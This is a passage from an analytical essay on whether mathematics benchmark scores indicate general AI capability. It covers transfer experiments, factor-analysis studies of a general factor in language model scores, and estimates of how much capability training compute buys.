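| More pre-training on mathematical text (Rho-Math) | Mistral-7B | 40.7 → 64.8 | 42.9 → 41.6 | 4 |
| Science, engineering and mathematics questions | Mistral-7B | 40.7 → 63.6 | 42.9 → 42.8 | 4 |
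| Short solutions in words | Mistral-7B | 40.7 → 72.4 | 42.9 → 41.7 | 2 |
| Short solutions with code | Mistral-7B | 40.7 → 67.9 | 42.9 → 42.4 | 2 |

The four models based on Mistral-7B gained 23 to 32 points on GSM8K, but their average scores on the general tests all fell slightly. The model with the highest GSM8K score improved on only two of the eight general tests. DeepSeekMath was the only model that more pre-training on mathematical text helped on six of the eight, although Zhou, Xu and colleagues report this as a general effect of such pre-training.

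Long chains of reasoning gave better results. The model LIMO, which its developers fine-tuned on just 817 mathematics problems with long, self-checking solutions, improved on its starting model by a relative 10.2% on GPQA and 11.8% on LogiQA, a test of logic. So few examples can't have taught the model much mathematics. According to Zhou, Xu and colleagues, the examples led it to reason at length, and its answers in other subjects also became longer. If so, part of what carried over was a tendency to use more inference compute. The same researchers also found gains outside mathematics from reinforcement learning, as Huan and colleagues did.

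Fine-tuning on long solutions helped LIMO and damaged Huan's model, but these results do not necessarily conflict. Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested only reasoning, and Huan's fine-tuned model also improved in science. Its scores fell most in spotting invented facts, common sense about time and following instructions. LIMO also used far fewer examples and started from a model that could already follow instructions, so it had less opportunity to lose existing abilities.

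Zhou, Xu and colleagues also tried training sets built around programming and broader kinds of reasoning, and none of those brought satisfactory gains across a wide range of tasks either. Replacing mathematics with coding as the sign of general intelligence would therefore raise the same difficulty.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which examined whether different language models solve problems in similar ways, suggests why mathematics may be a special case. There are few correct procedures for carrying, borrowing and multiplying, so successful models end up with similar strategies. Problems in science and common-sense reasoning can usually be solved by several good methods, and successful models can use different ones. If so, a model that is good at arithmetic may not have learned how to choose among methods. The argument applies much better to school word problems than to research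 mathematics, where the main achievement is often finding an unexpected method.

### Rankings among the models of 2026

The transfer experiments used small models with unusually narrow training. Leading developers train their models on mathematics, code, law and many other subjects at once, so a model could do well in all of them even if training in one did not improve the others. Someone choosing between these models needs to know whether the best one at mathematics is also the best at other work.

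In September 2026, the model with the highest mathematics score was not the best at software engineering. Epoch AI publishes versions of its capabilities index for single subjects. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, these keep the difficulty estimates from the general index but score each model only on benchmarks in that subject. GPT-6 Astra had the highest general score, 166, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a general score of 164 but beat Astra in software engineering by 167 to 164, a larger gap than Astra's two-point lead in the general index.

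Individual benchmarks show a similar pattern. Vellum, a software vendor, reproduces OpenAI's figures for FrontierMath Tier 4, where Astra scored 97.6% and Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%. Two of the tier's 43 problems are public and Epoch AI normally leaves them out, so these scores correspond to 40 and 36 problems out of 41. On a coding index from the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 67.0 and Fable 5.1 scored 67.2, both behind the older Fable 5 at 68.1. Astra's lead of four very hard mathematics problems did not carry over to coding. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* nevertheless calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date, which shows how much such a claim depends on the choice of test.

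Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in practical work. It scored 63.9% on database migration tasks, which involve moving a company's data from one system to another, compared with 42.7% for Sol. So a developer's newer model may be better at both mathematics and practical work, even when mathematics scores are a poor guide to which developer's model to buy.

Some differences between developers persist. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that, through most generations, Anthropic's models had done better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their general scores would suggest. The shortfall in mathematics had shrunk to within a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The pattern seems to result from what Anthropic chose to train for. A buyer who ranked models by mathematics alone would have undervalued Claude for programming.

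Learning during a task has less in common with mathematics than programming does. In June 2026, according to Digital Applied, Fable 5 led FrontierMath Tier 4 with 88%. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether AI systems get better at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly, and reported that they struggled to learn from experience. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 two months later suggest that newer systems may be better at this. But at least for a while, AI systems could solve most of a set of research-level mathematics problems and still have trouble improving at a game with practice.

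### Problems without agreed premises

In *Solving maths won't solve intelligence*, the mathematician Adam Kucharski disputes start-ups' claim that a machine that masters mathematical reasoning will have mastered intelligence. He argues that a mathematics problem comes with axioms everyone accepts for the purpose of solving it, while in most important decisions people disagree about the premises or don't know whether they are true.

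Kucharski's main example is the Prussian legal code of 1794, which aimed to cover every possible situation by logical rules. It ran to more than 17,000 articles but left technical terms undefined, so readers had to consult the older Roman law to understand it. Many cases had no answer in the code, and because judges weren't allowed to rely on earlier decisions, they used their own interpretation. Kucharski sees the same difficulty in modern technical work. Someone who builds a statistical model can check that the program runs, but also has to decide whether the assumptions are defensible, a question that proof can't settle.

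Some of his examples concern values more than intelligence. He asks what is fair and what is good, and two equally intelligent people can disagree about both. A machine that couldn't settle such questions would be in the same position as a person. His point about uncertain premises is harder to dismiss, because noticing a bad assumption is clearly part of intelligence, and a model has no chance to do that on an ordinary mathematics test.

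eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that the critic Gary Marcus applauded Astra's results but warned that mathematics offers right-or-wrong feedback and endless artificial practice that cancer research and military strategy lack. If the models are so good at mathematics because of that feedback, their scores will overstate how good the same methods can make them in other fields.

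The best reply to Kucharski is that a proxy doesn't have to resemble what it indicates, just as a blood test doesn't resemble an illness. School mathematics has no uncertain premises, yet among English pupils it was the examination result most closely tied to general intelligence. His objection shows that mathematics is only part of intelligence, but it doesn't settle whether mathematics is a good sign of the rest.

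Marcus's argument needs a different answer because it gives a reason why the link found in people might fail in machines. Optimists expect other subjects to follow anyway. The newsletter post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes the journalist Kevin Roose, who said that almost nobody was allowing for the possibility that models would get through every discipline as they were getting through mathematics. There is a little evidence for this in law. An executive at Harvey, a legal AI company, said in OpenAI's announcement that Astra distinguishes documents from established records and points out unsupported assumptions, which is close to the ability Kucharski finds missing. But he was endorsing a product on its maker's page, and Astra may have learned this from legal text rather than from mathematics. A fairer test would hide a doubtful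 assumption in each of many realistic problems and check whether the models best at mathematics are also best at noticing it.

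## Whether one general factor underlies model scores, and what it measures

Comparing a few leading models shows that the best one at mathematics need not be the best at other work. Finding out how often mathematical ability and other abilities go together requires comparing many models on many tests. In people, scores on different mental tests all correlate positively. This finding is called the positive manifold, and the general factor, g, summarises it. If language models also have a general factor, and mathematics scores correlate strongly with it, those scores would be a reasonable stand-in for general ability, at least when comparing models.

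### How factor analysis works

Suppose a researcher gives 12 tests to several hundred models and finds that every pair of tests correlates at 0.73. She rescales each test to a variance of 1, so the total variance is 12. Then she looks for the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Because the correlations are all equal, the best weights are equal too, and the variance of the sum is 1 + 11 × 0.73, or 9.03. This sum is the first principal component, and it accounts for 9.03/12, or 75%, of the total variance.

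For k tests with an average correlation of r, the formula is:

first component's share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

The average correlation between mental tests in people is about 0.47. If 12 tests all correlated at that level, their first principal component would explain 51% of the variance in scores. If the correlations are unequal, the share is at least this large. Twelve unrelated tests would give 8%, and twelve tests that ranked everyone identically would give 100%. The share is therefore mostly another way of stating the average correlation, and it does not explain why the tests correlate.

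Principal components summarise everything in the scores, including luck and the quirks of single tests. Factor analysis tries to separate those out, using a model of each score:

test score = loading × general factor + a part specific to that test

If two tests both have loadings of 0.85 on the general factor, that factor alone makes them correlate at 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.72. The factor's share of the variance is the average of the squared loadings. Researchers can add more factors for groups of tests that correlate more strongly than the general factor explains. To decide how many to keep, they often use parallel analysis, which generates random data for the same number of models and tests and keeps only the factors larger than chance would produce.

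### A general factor in 591 models

The best-known study of this kind is *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024). Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models whose scores were on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were slightly altered copies of one another, which could distort the correlations, so they kept only 591. They filtered partly by how similar the models' names were, which is a rough guide, but two larger samples gave very similar results.

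The 12 tests covered common sense, reading, history, ethics and law, health, miscellaneous knowledge and five kinds of mathematics. All the correlations between them were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 and averaging 0.73. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40–50% in studies of people. The 65.6% cannot be compared with the 75% in the example above, because it comes from squared loadings. Ilić and Gignac's model also has a second, smaller factor for the knowledge and reading tests, which accounts for some of the variance that a first component would include.

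The factor is stronger in models than in people partly because the models' tests were more reliable. People get tired or distracted and can answer only a limited number of questions, whereas half of the models' tests had about 300 questions or more. Ilić and Gignac put typical reliability at 0.97 for their tests and at perhaps 0.75 to 0.80 in practice for tests given to people. Random error lowers correlations, so with a reliability of 0.78, an observed correlation of 0.47 corresponds to 0.47/0.78, or 0.60, between error-free scores. This correction closes about half the gap between people and models.

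The tests were also more alike than those in a full intelligence battery. None measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU and shared its four-option multiple-choice format. Desai and colleagues found that a shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared subject did, so some of this general factor may be skill at multiple choice.

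Before testing their hypotheses, Ilić and Gignac also dropped questions that lacked a positive item-total correlation, meaning that models with higher scores on the rest of the test were no more likely to get them right. Such questions often have a wrong answer key or confusing wording. But dropping them makes each test more consistent, and more consistent tests correlate more strongly with one another. They selected questions within each test, so the selection alone is unlikely to have created a correlation between tests of different subjects, such as history and algebra.

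The researchers expected a statistical model with four separate abilities under the general factor, as in theories of human intelligence, but it gave impossible results (negative variances). A model with a single factor didn't fit well either. They settled on a general factor plus one knowledge-and-reading factor after exploring the data, so this structure describes those 591 language models well but still needs testing on others.

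### How closely mathematics follows the factor

A mathematics test had the highest loading of all, 0.96, which is the most encouraging result for using mathematics as a proxy. The test had 53 questions on high-school statistics, abstract algebra and econometrics. Ilić and Gignac note that arithmetic has also been the strongest indicator of g in several studies of people. They suggest that a model needs precision, error correction and skill with symbols to do well at mathematics, and that these help with many other tasks.

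The other four mathematics tests were less impressive. The correlations in this table are averages calculated from the study's published figures.

| Mathematics test | Questions | Average correlation with the seven other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics, algebra and econometrics | 53 | 0.78 |
| GSM8K word problems | 1,319 | 0.69 |
| Elementary and high-school mathematics | 29 | 0.65 |
| Elementary mathematics (reasoning) | 51 | 0.60 |
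| Elementary mathematics (procedures) | 41 | 0.51 |

The top test correlated more strongly with the tests outside mathematics (0.78) than with the four other mathematics tests (0.72). It may be a good general test that happens to consist of mathematics. Questions about statistics and econometrics probably test textbook knowledge as well as the ability to calculate.

The high loading also comes partly from how the statistical model divides the variance. The knowledge and reading tests share some of their variance with the second factor, which leaves less for the general factor, while the mathematics tests load only on the general factor. Mathematics stands out less in the raw correlations. The health questions correlated almost as strongly with the four weaker mathematics tests (0.68 on average) as the top mathematics test did (0.72). As a single test to represent all 12, the health questions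 could have done about as well as the top mathematics test.

The weaker tests were also too hard for many of these models. Average scores on the three short ones were between 31% and 33%, where guessing gives 25%, and half the models scored below 9% on GSM8K. Scores that close to guessing contain little information, so they can't correlate strongly with other scores. Tests like these are too easy for the leading models of 2026, which get nearly full marks, so a loading measured in early 2024 may not hold for them.

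### One factor or three

In an earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors instead of one. These were comprehension, which accounted for 33% of the variance, language modelling (predicting the next token), with 31%, and reasoning, with 17%. The average correlation was 0.56, and the researchers concluded that the models' abilities were "not monolithic".

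Both mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH, loaded heavily on reasoning, but model size correlated more strongly with comprehension (0.70) than with reasoning (0.51). Mathematics scores and size may therefore reflect partly different abilities, which fits the later finding by Zhou and colleagues that bigger models mainly had more knowledge. These correlations are very uncertain because there were so few models. The 95% interval for size and reasoning is 0.19 to 0.73.

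Burnell and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned to follow instructions tended to do better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). This complicates using a model's loss as a direct measure of intelligence, because fine-tuning can apparently make a model worse at predicting ordinary text while making it better at solving problems.

The three factors are not strong evidence against a general one. The statistical fit was poor, as expected with almost as many tasks as models. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, so a general factor could still underlie all three, as in many theories of human intelligence. Reasoning and language modelling were only weakly correlated, at 0.22.

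A newer and larger study, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), again found one factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. The 75% comes from factor loadings, so the right comparison is with Ilić and Gignac's 65.6%.

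Haznitrama and colleagues take this as a limitation of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. They gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. One was Raven's Progressive Matrices, the reasoning test that Frey and Detterman compared with the SAT. The test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. The models' scores on the picture version barely correlated with their average on ordinary benchmarks (0.09). They correlated much more strongly (0.87) with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another test of visual patterns, but that figure is based on only six models.

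The models did worse with pictures than with text on all three tests, but their average score across the three still correlated at 0.86 with their general benchmark average. With ten models, these numbers are imprecise, but the result for Raven's suggests that the single factor depends partly on which tests people usually run. A collection with more visual puzzles might well have produced a second factor.

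### Whether the factor is really model size

Models vary in size much more than people do, and some are hundreds of times bigger than others. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, so size accounted for about 29% of its variance. General ability rose steeply with size up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. If bigger models do better at everything, size could make test scores correlate even if the tests had nothing else in common.

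Kearns examined this possibility in his master's thesis at Oxford. He used a public leaderboard with complete results for 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that includes detecting sarcasm, working out logical formulas and naming the shape that a piece of code would draw. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 when Kearns predicted each score from the model's parameter count, subtracted the prediction and correlated what was left.

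A rough calculation shows what this drop means. Size accounted for between 12% and 52% of the variance in the two tasks at the extremes, so suppose it accounts for 30% in each of two typical tasks. If size were all they had in common, they would correlate at 0.30, and controlling for size would reduce that to zero. But they correlate at 0.64, so the correlation after controlling for size is:

(0.64 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.49

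This is very close to what Kearns found. Model size explains a good deal of the positive manifold but not most of it, and the remaining correlation of 0.48 is about as high as the average correlation between mental tests in people.

Parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, however, because it leaves out the amount of training text. Controlling for training compute might have reduced the correlation further, but researchers don't know how much compute was used to train most of the models on a public leaderboard.

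Kearns also argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for model size. In his ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. (This figure leaves out variance specific to individual tasks, so it can't be compared with the percentages above either.) Size accounted for 47% of the variation in this factor, a close connection that still leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

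His alternative, which he calls the structured capabilities model, puts size in at the start:

ability = weight × log(parameters) + a remainder for each model

rescaled score = loadings × abilities + error

The rescaling accounts for the S-shaped curve that scores follow as models grow, starting at the level of guessing, rising, and then flattening out near 100%. In the statistical model that includes size, the dominant factor disappears, and the three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. This statistical model also does better than one without size on two standard measures that weigh accuracy against complexity.

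But the S-shaped curve, rather than the inclusion of size, seems to have removed the dominant factor. When Kearns kept the curve but left out size, the biggest factors accounted for almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%). All the main factors in his preferred model also still rise with size. Two abilities that both grow with size will tend to correlate, so splitting one factor in two doesn't rule out a general ability.

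Kearns also tested whether his statistical model could predict results on new tasks. He left out one task at a time, fitted the relationship on the 80% of models with the lowest scores, and predicted the scores of the rest. The average error was 1.16 using the abilities his model estimated and 1.47 using principal components, the method Ruan and colleagues used. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from a single task. Predicting from size alone was much worse, with an error of 3.56. If the general dimension were only a stand-in for size, it should have predicted no better than size.

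### Models released at different times

Release date could produce a general factor in the same way. Among phones sold over the past 15 years, screen sharpness, camera quality and storage would correlate strongly because newer phones are better on all three, even though separate teams of engineers improved each part. Scores from models released over several years would also correlate, whether or not the models had a general ability.

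Epoch AI found strong correlations between benchmarks, with medians between 0.68 and 0.79 both for pairs in the same category and for pairs in different ones. It warns that these correlations depend heavily on the range of models included, because general capability is closely tied to training compute and release date. In a summary of the work, it adds that correlations are higher for benchmarks that cover a long period with few results, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. One of its examples is FrontierMath, where scores correlate highly with those on other benchmarks over the whole period, even though current models with similar general ability score differently on it.

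In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked at time periods separately, using four tests: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and the programming benchmark HumanEval.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that in the first of these periods developers all used the same recipe of bigger networks and more text, so models differed mainly in how far developers had taken it. Later, developers began to specialise in reasoning, programming and tool use, and these abilities became less correlated across models.

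This is plausible, but the samples are far too small to establish it. When Krakauer generated random data for seven models and four unrelated tests, the first component held at least 64% of the variance about one time in 20. With only four models, chance produces a share that large more often. The last figure in the table is therefore not evidence of a general factor, nor is it good evidence of the factor's decline. Krakauer accepts that the result for four models is only descriptive. Parallel analysis didn't support a second factor in any of the samples large enough to test.

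Correlations may also have fallen because the best models were close to full marks on some of these tests by late 2024. When scores hardly differ, the ranking depends largely on chance. The same narrowing of range lowered the SAT's correlation with Raven's among university students.

Krakauer's second analysis better shows how much release date matters. He added GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, and used the 19 models that had scores on all five tests. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the test. When he fitted a straight line to each test's scores over time and kept only how far each model was above or below it, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%.

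Some of the general factor came from models improving over time, but most of it remained after a linear time trend was removed. Models that did well on one test for their date tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.71. The sample is small, though, and subtracting a straight line doesn't fully remove a trend that speeds up or slows down. Krakauer also did not control for size or training compute, so the models that were ahead of their time may just have been larger or trained with more compute.

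### Where mathematics and other abilities come apart

Even with a strong general factor, models can differ in smaller ways that matter to a buyer. Krakauer looked for these differences by removing the first component and correlating what remained. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that getting better at one kind of task means getting worse at another.

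The negative average correlation comes mostly from arithmetic. The five tests had nearly equal weights in the first component, so once it is removed, each model's leftover scores must add up to almost zero. A model that is above its general level on some tests must then be below it on others. With five tests, this forces the average correlation to about −1/4, whatever the models are like. Removing only the time trend has no such effect, and when Krakauer did that, all ten correlations were positive. These results therefore show no sign of a trade-off between abilities.

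After the first component was removed, the two mathematics tests fell into different groups. MATH, which consists of competition problems, went with the difficult science questions of GPQA Diamond (0.59), and GSM8K, which consists of school word problems, went with the programming test HumanEval (0.53). GSM8K and GPQA Diamond were strongly opposed (−0.80). Ilić and Gignac's five mathematics tests didn't form a group of their own either. "Mathematical ability" may therefore be too broad a label for what these tests measure, and the choice of mathematics test matters as much as the decision to test mathematics.

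Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) found one large component in model scores, interpreted as general capability, and a much smaller one that was borderline significant in a parallel analysis. The smaller component separates agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, usually with software tools, from mathematics and tasks involving images. Epoch AI nicknamed it "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models.

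A second component nearly always has two opposed ends, because when the first gives every benchmark a positive weight, the second must mix positive and negative weights to be uncorrelated with it. A model with a high Claudiness score is therefore worse at mathematics than its general level would suggest, but not necessarily bad at it. The analysis does show which benchmarks were at each end, though the component was borderline, so the exact list could be partly chance.

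Epoch AI later found lasting differences between Claude's software engineering and mathematics scores, which makes it less likely that the second dimension is due to chance. Claude's shortfall in mathematics has been shrinking, so this dimension probably reflects training choices more than any deep division between kinds of intelligence.

The general component is large enough that a mathematics score, used as a proxy, will usually separate a strong model from a weak one. But two leading models released in the same month differ little on that component, so the second dimension could easily decide which is better for a particular job. Agentic tasks are also much closer than mathematics to the work that many companies want to automate.

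### Shared ability and other explanations

Even if everyone accepted the general factor as a statistic, models might not have a single general ability. Psychologists have debated the same question about people for over a century. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that tests can all correlate positively without any general ability, as long as they draw on overlapping sets of smaller skills.

Suppose there are 100 small skills, such as knowing what a median is or keeping track of who "she" refers to, and that they vary independently from model to model. Each test uses 73 of them, chosen at random. Two tests will then share about 53 skills (73% of 73), and their scores will correlate at 53/73, or 0.73. Ilić and Gignac found the same average correlation, but no model in this example has any general ability. Broad training text could supply many such skills.

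The example also shows why the distinction between one general ability and many separate skills doesn't always matter. If future tasks draw on the same 100 skills, a model's average score will predict its performance on them as well as it would if the score measured a general ability. The prediction fails when a task needs skills that the tests never used, such as learning the rules of an unfamiliar game. A general ability would still help somewhat with such a task, but a large stock of separate skills might not.

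If training a bigger network makes a model more capable in general, and that capability raises all its scores, then size and ability are two steps in the same process rather than rival explanations, as Kearns's word "proxy" suggests they are. Controlling for size would then remove part of the real ability too. In Kearns's own model, size affects abilities, which in turn affect scores. On that reading, the link between size and the general factor supports Barak's view that compute produces intelligence. But the correlations would look the same if bigger models just stored more separate skills.

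It is harder to argue that the effect of release date reflects ability, because newer models generally had more compute, better methods, more carefully chosen text and more training on problems like those in the benchmarks. Krakauer's 77% shows that release date doesn't explain everything, but it can't separate these causes.

Shared training data is the least tested explanation for the general factor. Most developers train on similar collections of internet text, so a developer with a cleaner or larger collection could gain on every test. A developer that prepares its models for one well-known benchmark also probably prepares them for the others, and this alone would create a general factor of test preparation. Ilić and Gignac could not check for this because too few developers publish details of their training data. They call their factor "artificial general ability" instead of intelligence,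 and leave open whether it reflects achievement, as examination marks partly do. Testing enough models on private benchmarks that no developer has prepared for would help settle the question.

The models in these studies are not a random sample either. Kearns points out that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and that the set of models changes much faster than any human population. If a company cancels every model with an obvious weakness, abilities will look more strongly correlated than they are.

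All of these causes probably contribute. The general factor is too strong, and remains after too many adjustments, to be an effect of size alone or time alone. Nobody has yet controlled for compute, date and training data together, so a common ability could account for a large share of the factor or quite a small one.

This uncertainty matters little for ranking models that differ widely. It matters more for inferring a single new model's abilities from its mathematics score. A loading of 0.96 describes how models differed from one another in early 2024, when most developers were improving many abilities at once. It doesn't predict what will happen if a developer improves mathematics alone, as in the Mistral-7B experiments. A model trained that way would be far from the usual pattern, but a buyer couldn't tell this from its mathematics score without running the other tests.

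## How much capability a unit of compute buys

Models' scores on different benchmarks mostly rise together, so researchers can summarise them in one number and compare it with training compute. The comparison shows how much capability a FLOP yields and how fast that amount changes, which anyone using compute to track progress over the years needs to know.

### One scale for many benchmarks

No single benchmark covers a long enough period. GPT-2 would score 0% on FrontierMath, and current models get nearly full marks on older tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore used models with scores on several benchmarks to put all the benchmarks on one scale. Their formula is:

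score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the benchmark's slope shows how quickly scores rise with capability. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 50% on the easier one, while model B scores 73% on the easier one and 50% on the harder one. Model B must then be one unit more capable than model A, and the harder benchmark one unit more difficult than the easier one. Model A, which has not been tested on the harder benchmark, should therefore score 27% on it.

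Ho and colleagues solved this problem for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once by finding the values that best fitted 1,324 scores. They left out release dates and training compute, so they built the scale without assuming that either raises capability.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a regularly updated version of this scale, now built from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and requires at least four benchmark results for each model. An index value means nothing by itself, but differences between values can be informative. For example, *Interpreting ECI*, by Epoch AI, reports that GPT-5 nano (138.8) solves 8% of FrontierMath, while GPT-5 mini (142.0) solves 19%.

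There is some evidence that the scale measures more than skill at its own benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used it to predict models' time horizons, which are the lengths of tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete at a given success rate. The scale predicted these well, with an R² of 0.85 compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks. FrontierMath alone reached 0.97, but this result is based on only about ten models, too few to strongly support using mathematics as a proxy. The time-horizon tasks also all involve software, so the results provide little evidence about performance in law or medicine.

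Ho and colleagues also checked whether developers had inflated their models' scores by training for well-known tests. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on benchmarks that leading developers publicly report than on benchmarks they don't. The best models improve by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap amounts to less than three months of progress, and it could easily be due to chance.

### Separating compute from better methods

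To relate capability to compute, Ho and colleagues use a formula much like the one Ruan and colleagues fitted within model families:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here log is the natural logarithm, k measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b represents the quality of the methods. When researchers find better methods, b rises and the same compute produces a more capable model.

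Compute and methods have improved together, so it is hard to separate their effects by comparing old models with new ones. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k from families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta, and the average k was 0.168. At that rate, ten times the compute adds 0.168 × 2.303, or 0.39 units.

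With k fixed, they could subtract the contribution of compute from each leading model's capability and see how the rest changed over time. It rose by 0.297 units a year, which gives:

yearly saving in compute = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Reaching a given capability therefore took about a sixth as much training compute each year as the year before. Without better methods, going from GPT-4, at 1.60 units, to GPT-5, at 2.65, would have taken about 500 times GPT-4's compute.

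The estimate of six is very uncertain, mainly because k is:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly saving in compute (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times (2–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times (1–10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times (7–50) |

A low k raises the estimate in two ways. Compute accounts for less of the past improvement, so b must have risen faster, and matching a given rise in b would take more compute. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the result for LLaMA 3.1 but found no strong reason to exclude it.

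Other approaches gave different estimates of how much the compute needed for the same capability falls each year. Estimating k from all the models together gave a factor of 2.7, which is probably too low because it attributes some of the benefit of better methods to compute. A regression on compute and release date gave a factor of 20. Comparing newer models directly with older ones they matched using less compute gave factors from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10.

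### Three times a year or six

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier study Ho also led, estimated a compute saving of 2.8 times a year. This is close to the threefold figure Crox used to correct Cotra's forecast. The total saving from 2012 to 2023 was a factor of 22,000.

That total may be too high. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Whitfill that correcting for the link between compute and measured efficiency might reduce it about tenfold. Using experiments and published results, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimate a total of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

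These rates look fairly similar, but the differences compound. Suppose a capability takes 10^25 FLOP to produce today:

| Yearly saving | Training compute for the same capability after three years |
|---|---|
| 2.1 times | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3 times | 4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 6 times | 5 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 20 times | 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP |

If algorithmic progress is sixfold a year rather than threefold, the difference after three years is eightfold. At either rate, a fixed number of FLOP soon stops corresponding to a fixed level of capability, which makes it awkward to write such a number into law. Correcting for this progress would help, but nobody knows how large the correction should be well enough to compare models several years apart with any precision.

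### Why GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with less compute

A model can be more capable than one released a few months earlier despite using less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, though the exact amounts are uncertain. GPT-5 is still 0.56 units higher on Ho and colleagues' scale. With unchanged methods, that gain would have taken about 28 times GPT-4.5's compute.

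Until GPT-5, OpenAI used roughly a hundred times as much compute for each whole-numbered GPT model as for the one before. Continuing this trend would have required about 10^27 FLOP to pre-train GPT-5, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer.

Scaling did not fail with GPT-4.5, though the model disappointed some people. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, puts its pre-training compute at ten times GPT-4's and finds that it did at least as well as a trend fitted to Meta's Llama 3 models would predict. In Ho and colleagues' figures, ten times the compute should add 0.39 units, and GPT-4.5 gained 0.49.

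But GPT-4.5 came out two years after GPT-4, and better methods should have added another 0.6 units in that time. Much of that improvement in methods probably came from training models to reason at length, which OpenAI had not done with GPT-4.5.

In an illustrative example from Epoch AI, a developer might once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new reasoning techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance after only $20 million of pre-training. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI applied these techniques to a smaller model because doing so at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken more time, data and experiments than it had available.

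GPT-5 also shows why comparing models released close together is a poor way to measure algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the training compute. Treating this difference as one month's progress would imply that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, a year.

### A small model with a large teacher

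Distillation can weaken the relation between compute and capability further, because a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Wani, Page and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, report that an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 86% on the 2024 AIME, while Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 85.7%. They say the Qwen model took nearly 60,000 times as much compute to train as the distilled model.

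For the small model, they count only the 8.5 × 10^20 FLOP used for distillation, in which the teacher generated about 600 million tokens of examples and the small model trained on them. They leave out the small model's earlier pre-training, which they put at 1.73 × 10^24 FLOP, and the teacher's training, which they put at 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

They also overstate the compute for the larger model. It is a mixture of experts that uses only 22 billion of its parameters for each token, but they count all 235 billion. Correcting these choices one at a time changes the result completely:

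| What the comparison counts | Small model (FLOP) | Large model (FLOP) | Large model's compute relative to small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only, as reported | 8.5 × 10^20 | 5.1 × 10^25 | 60,000 times |
| Also the small model's pre-training | 1.7 × 10^24 | 5.1 × 10^25 | 29 times |
| Only the large model's active parameters | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 2.7 times |
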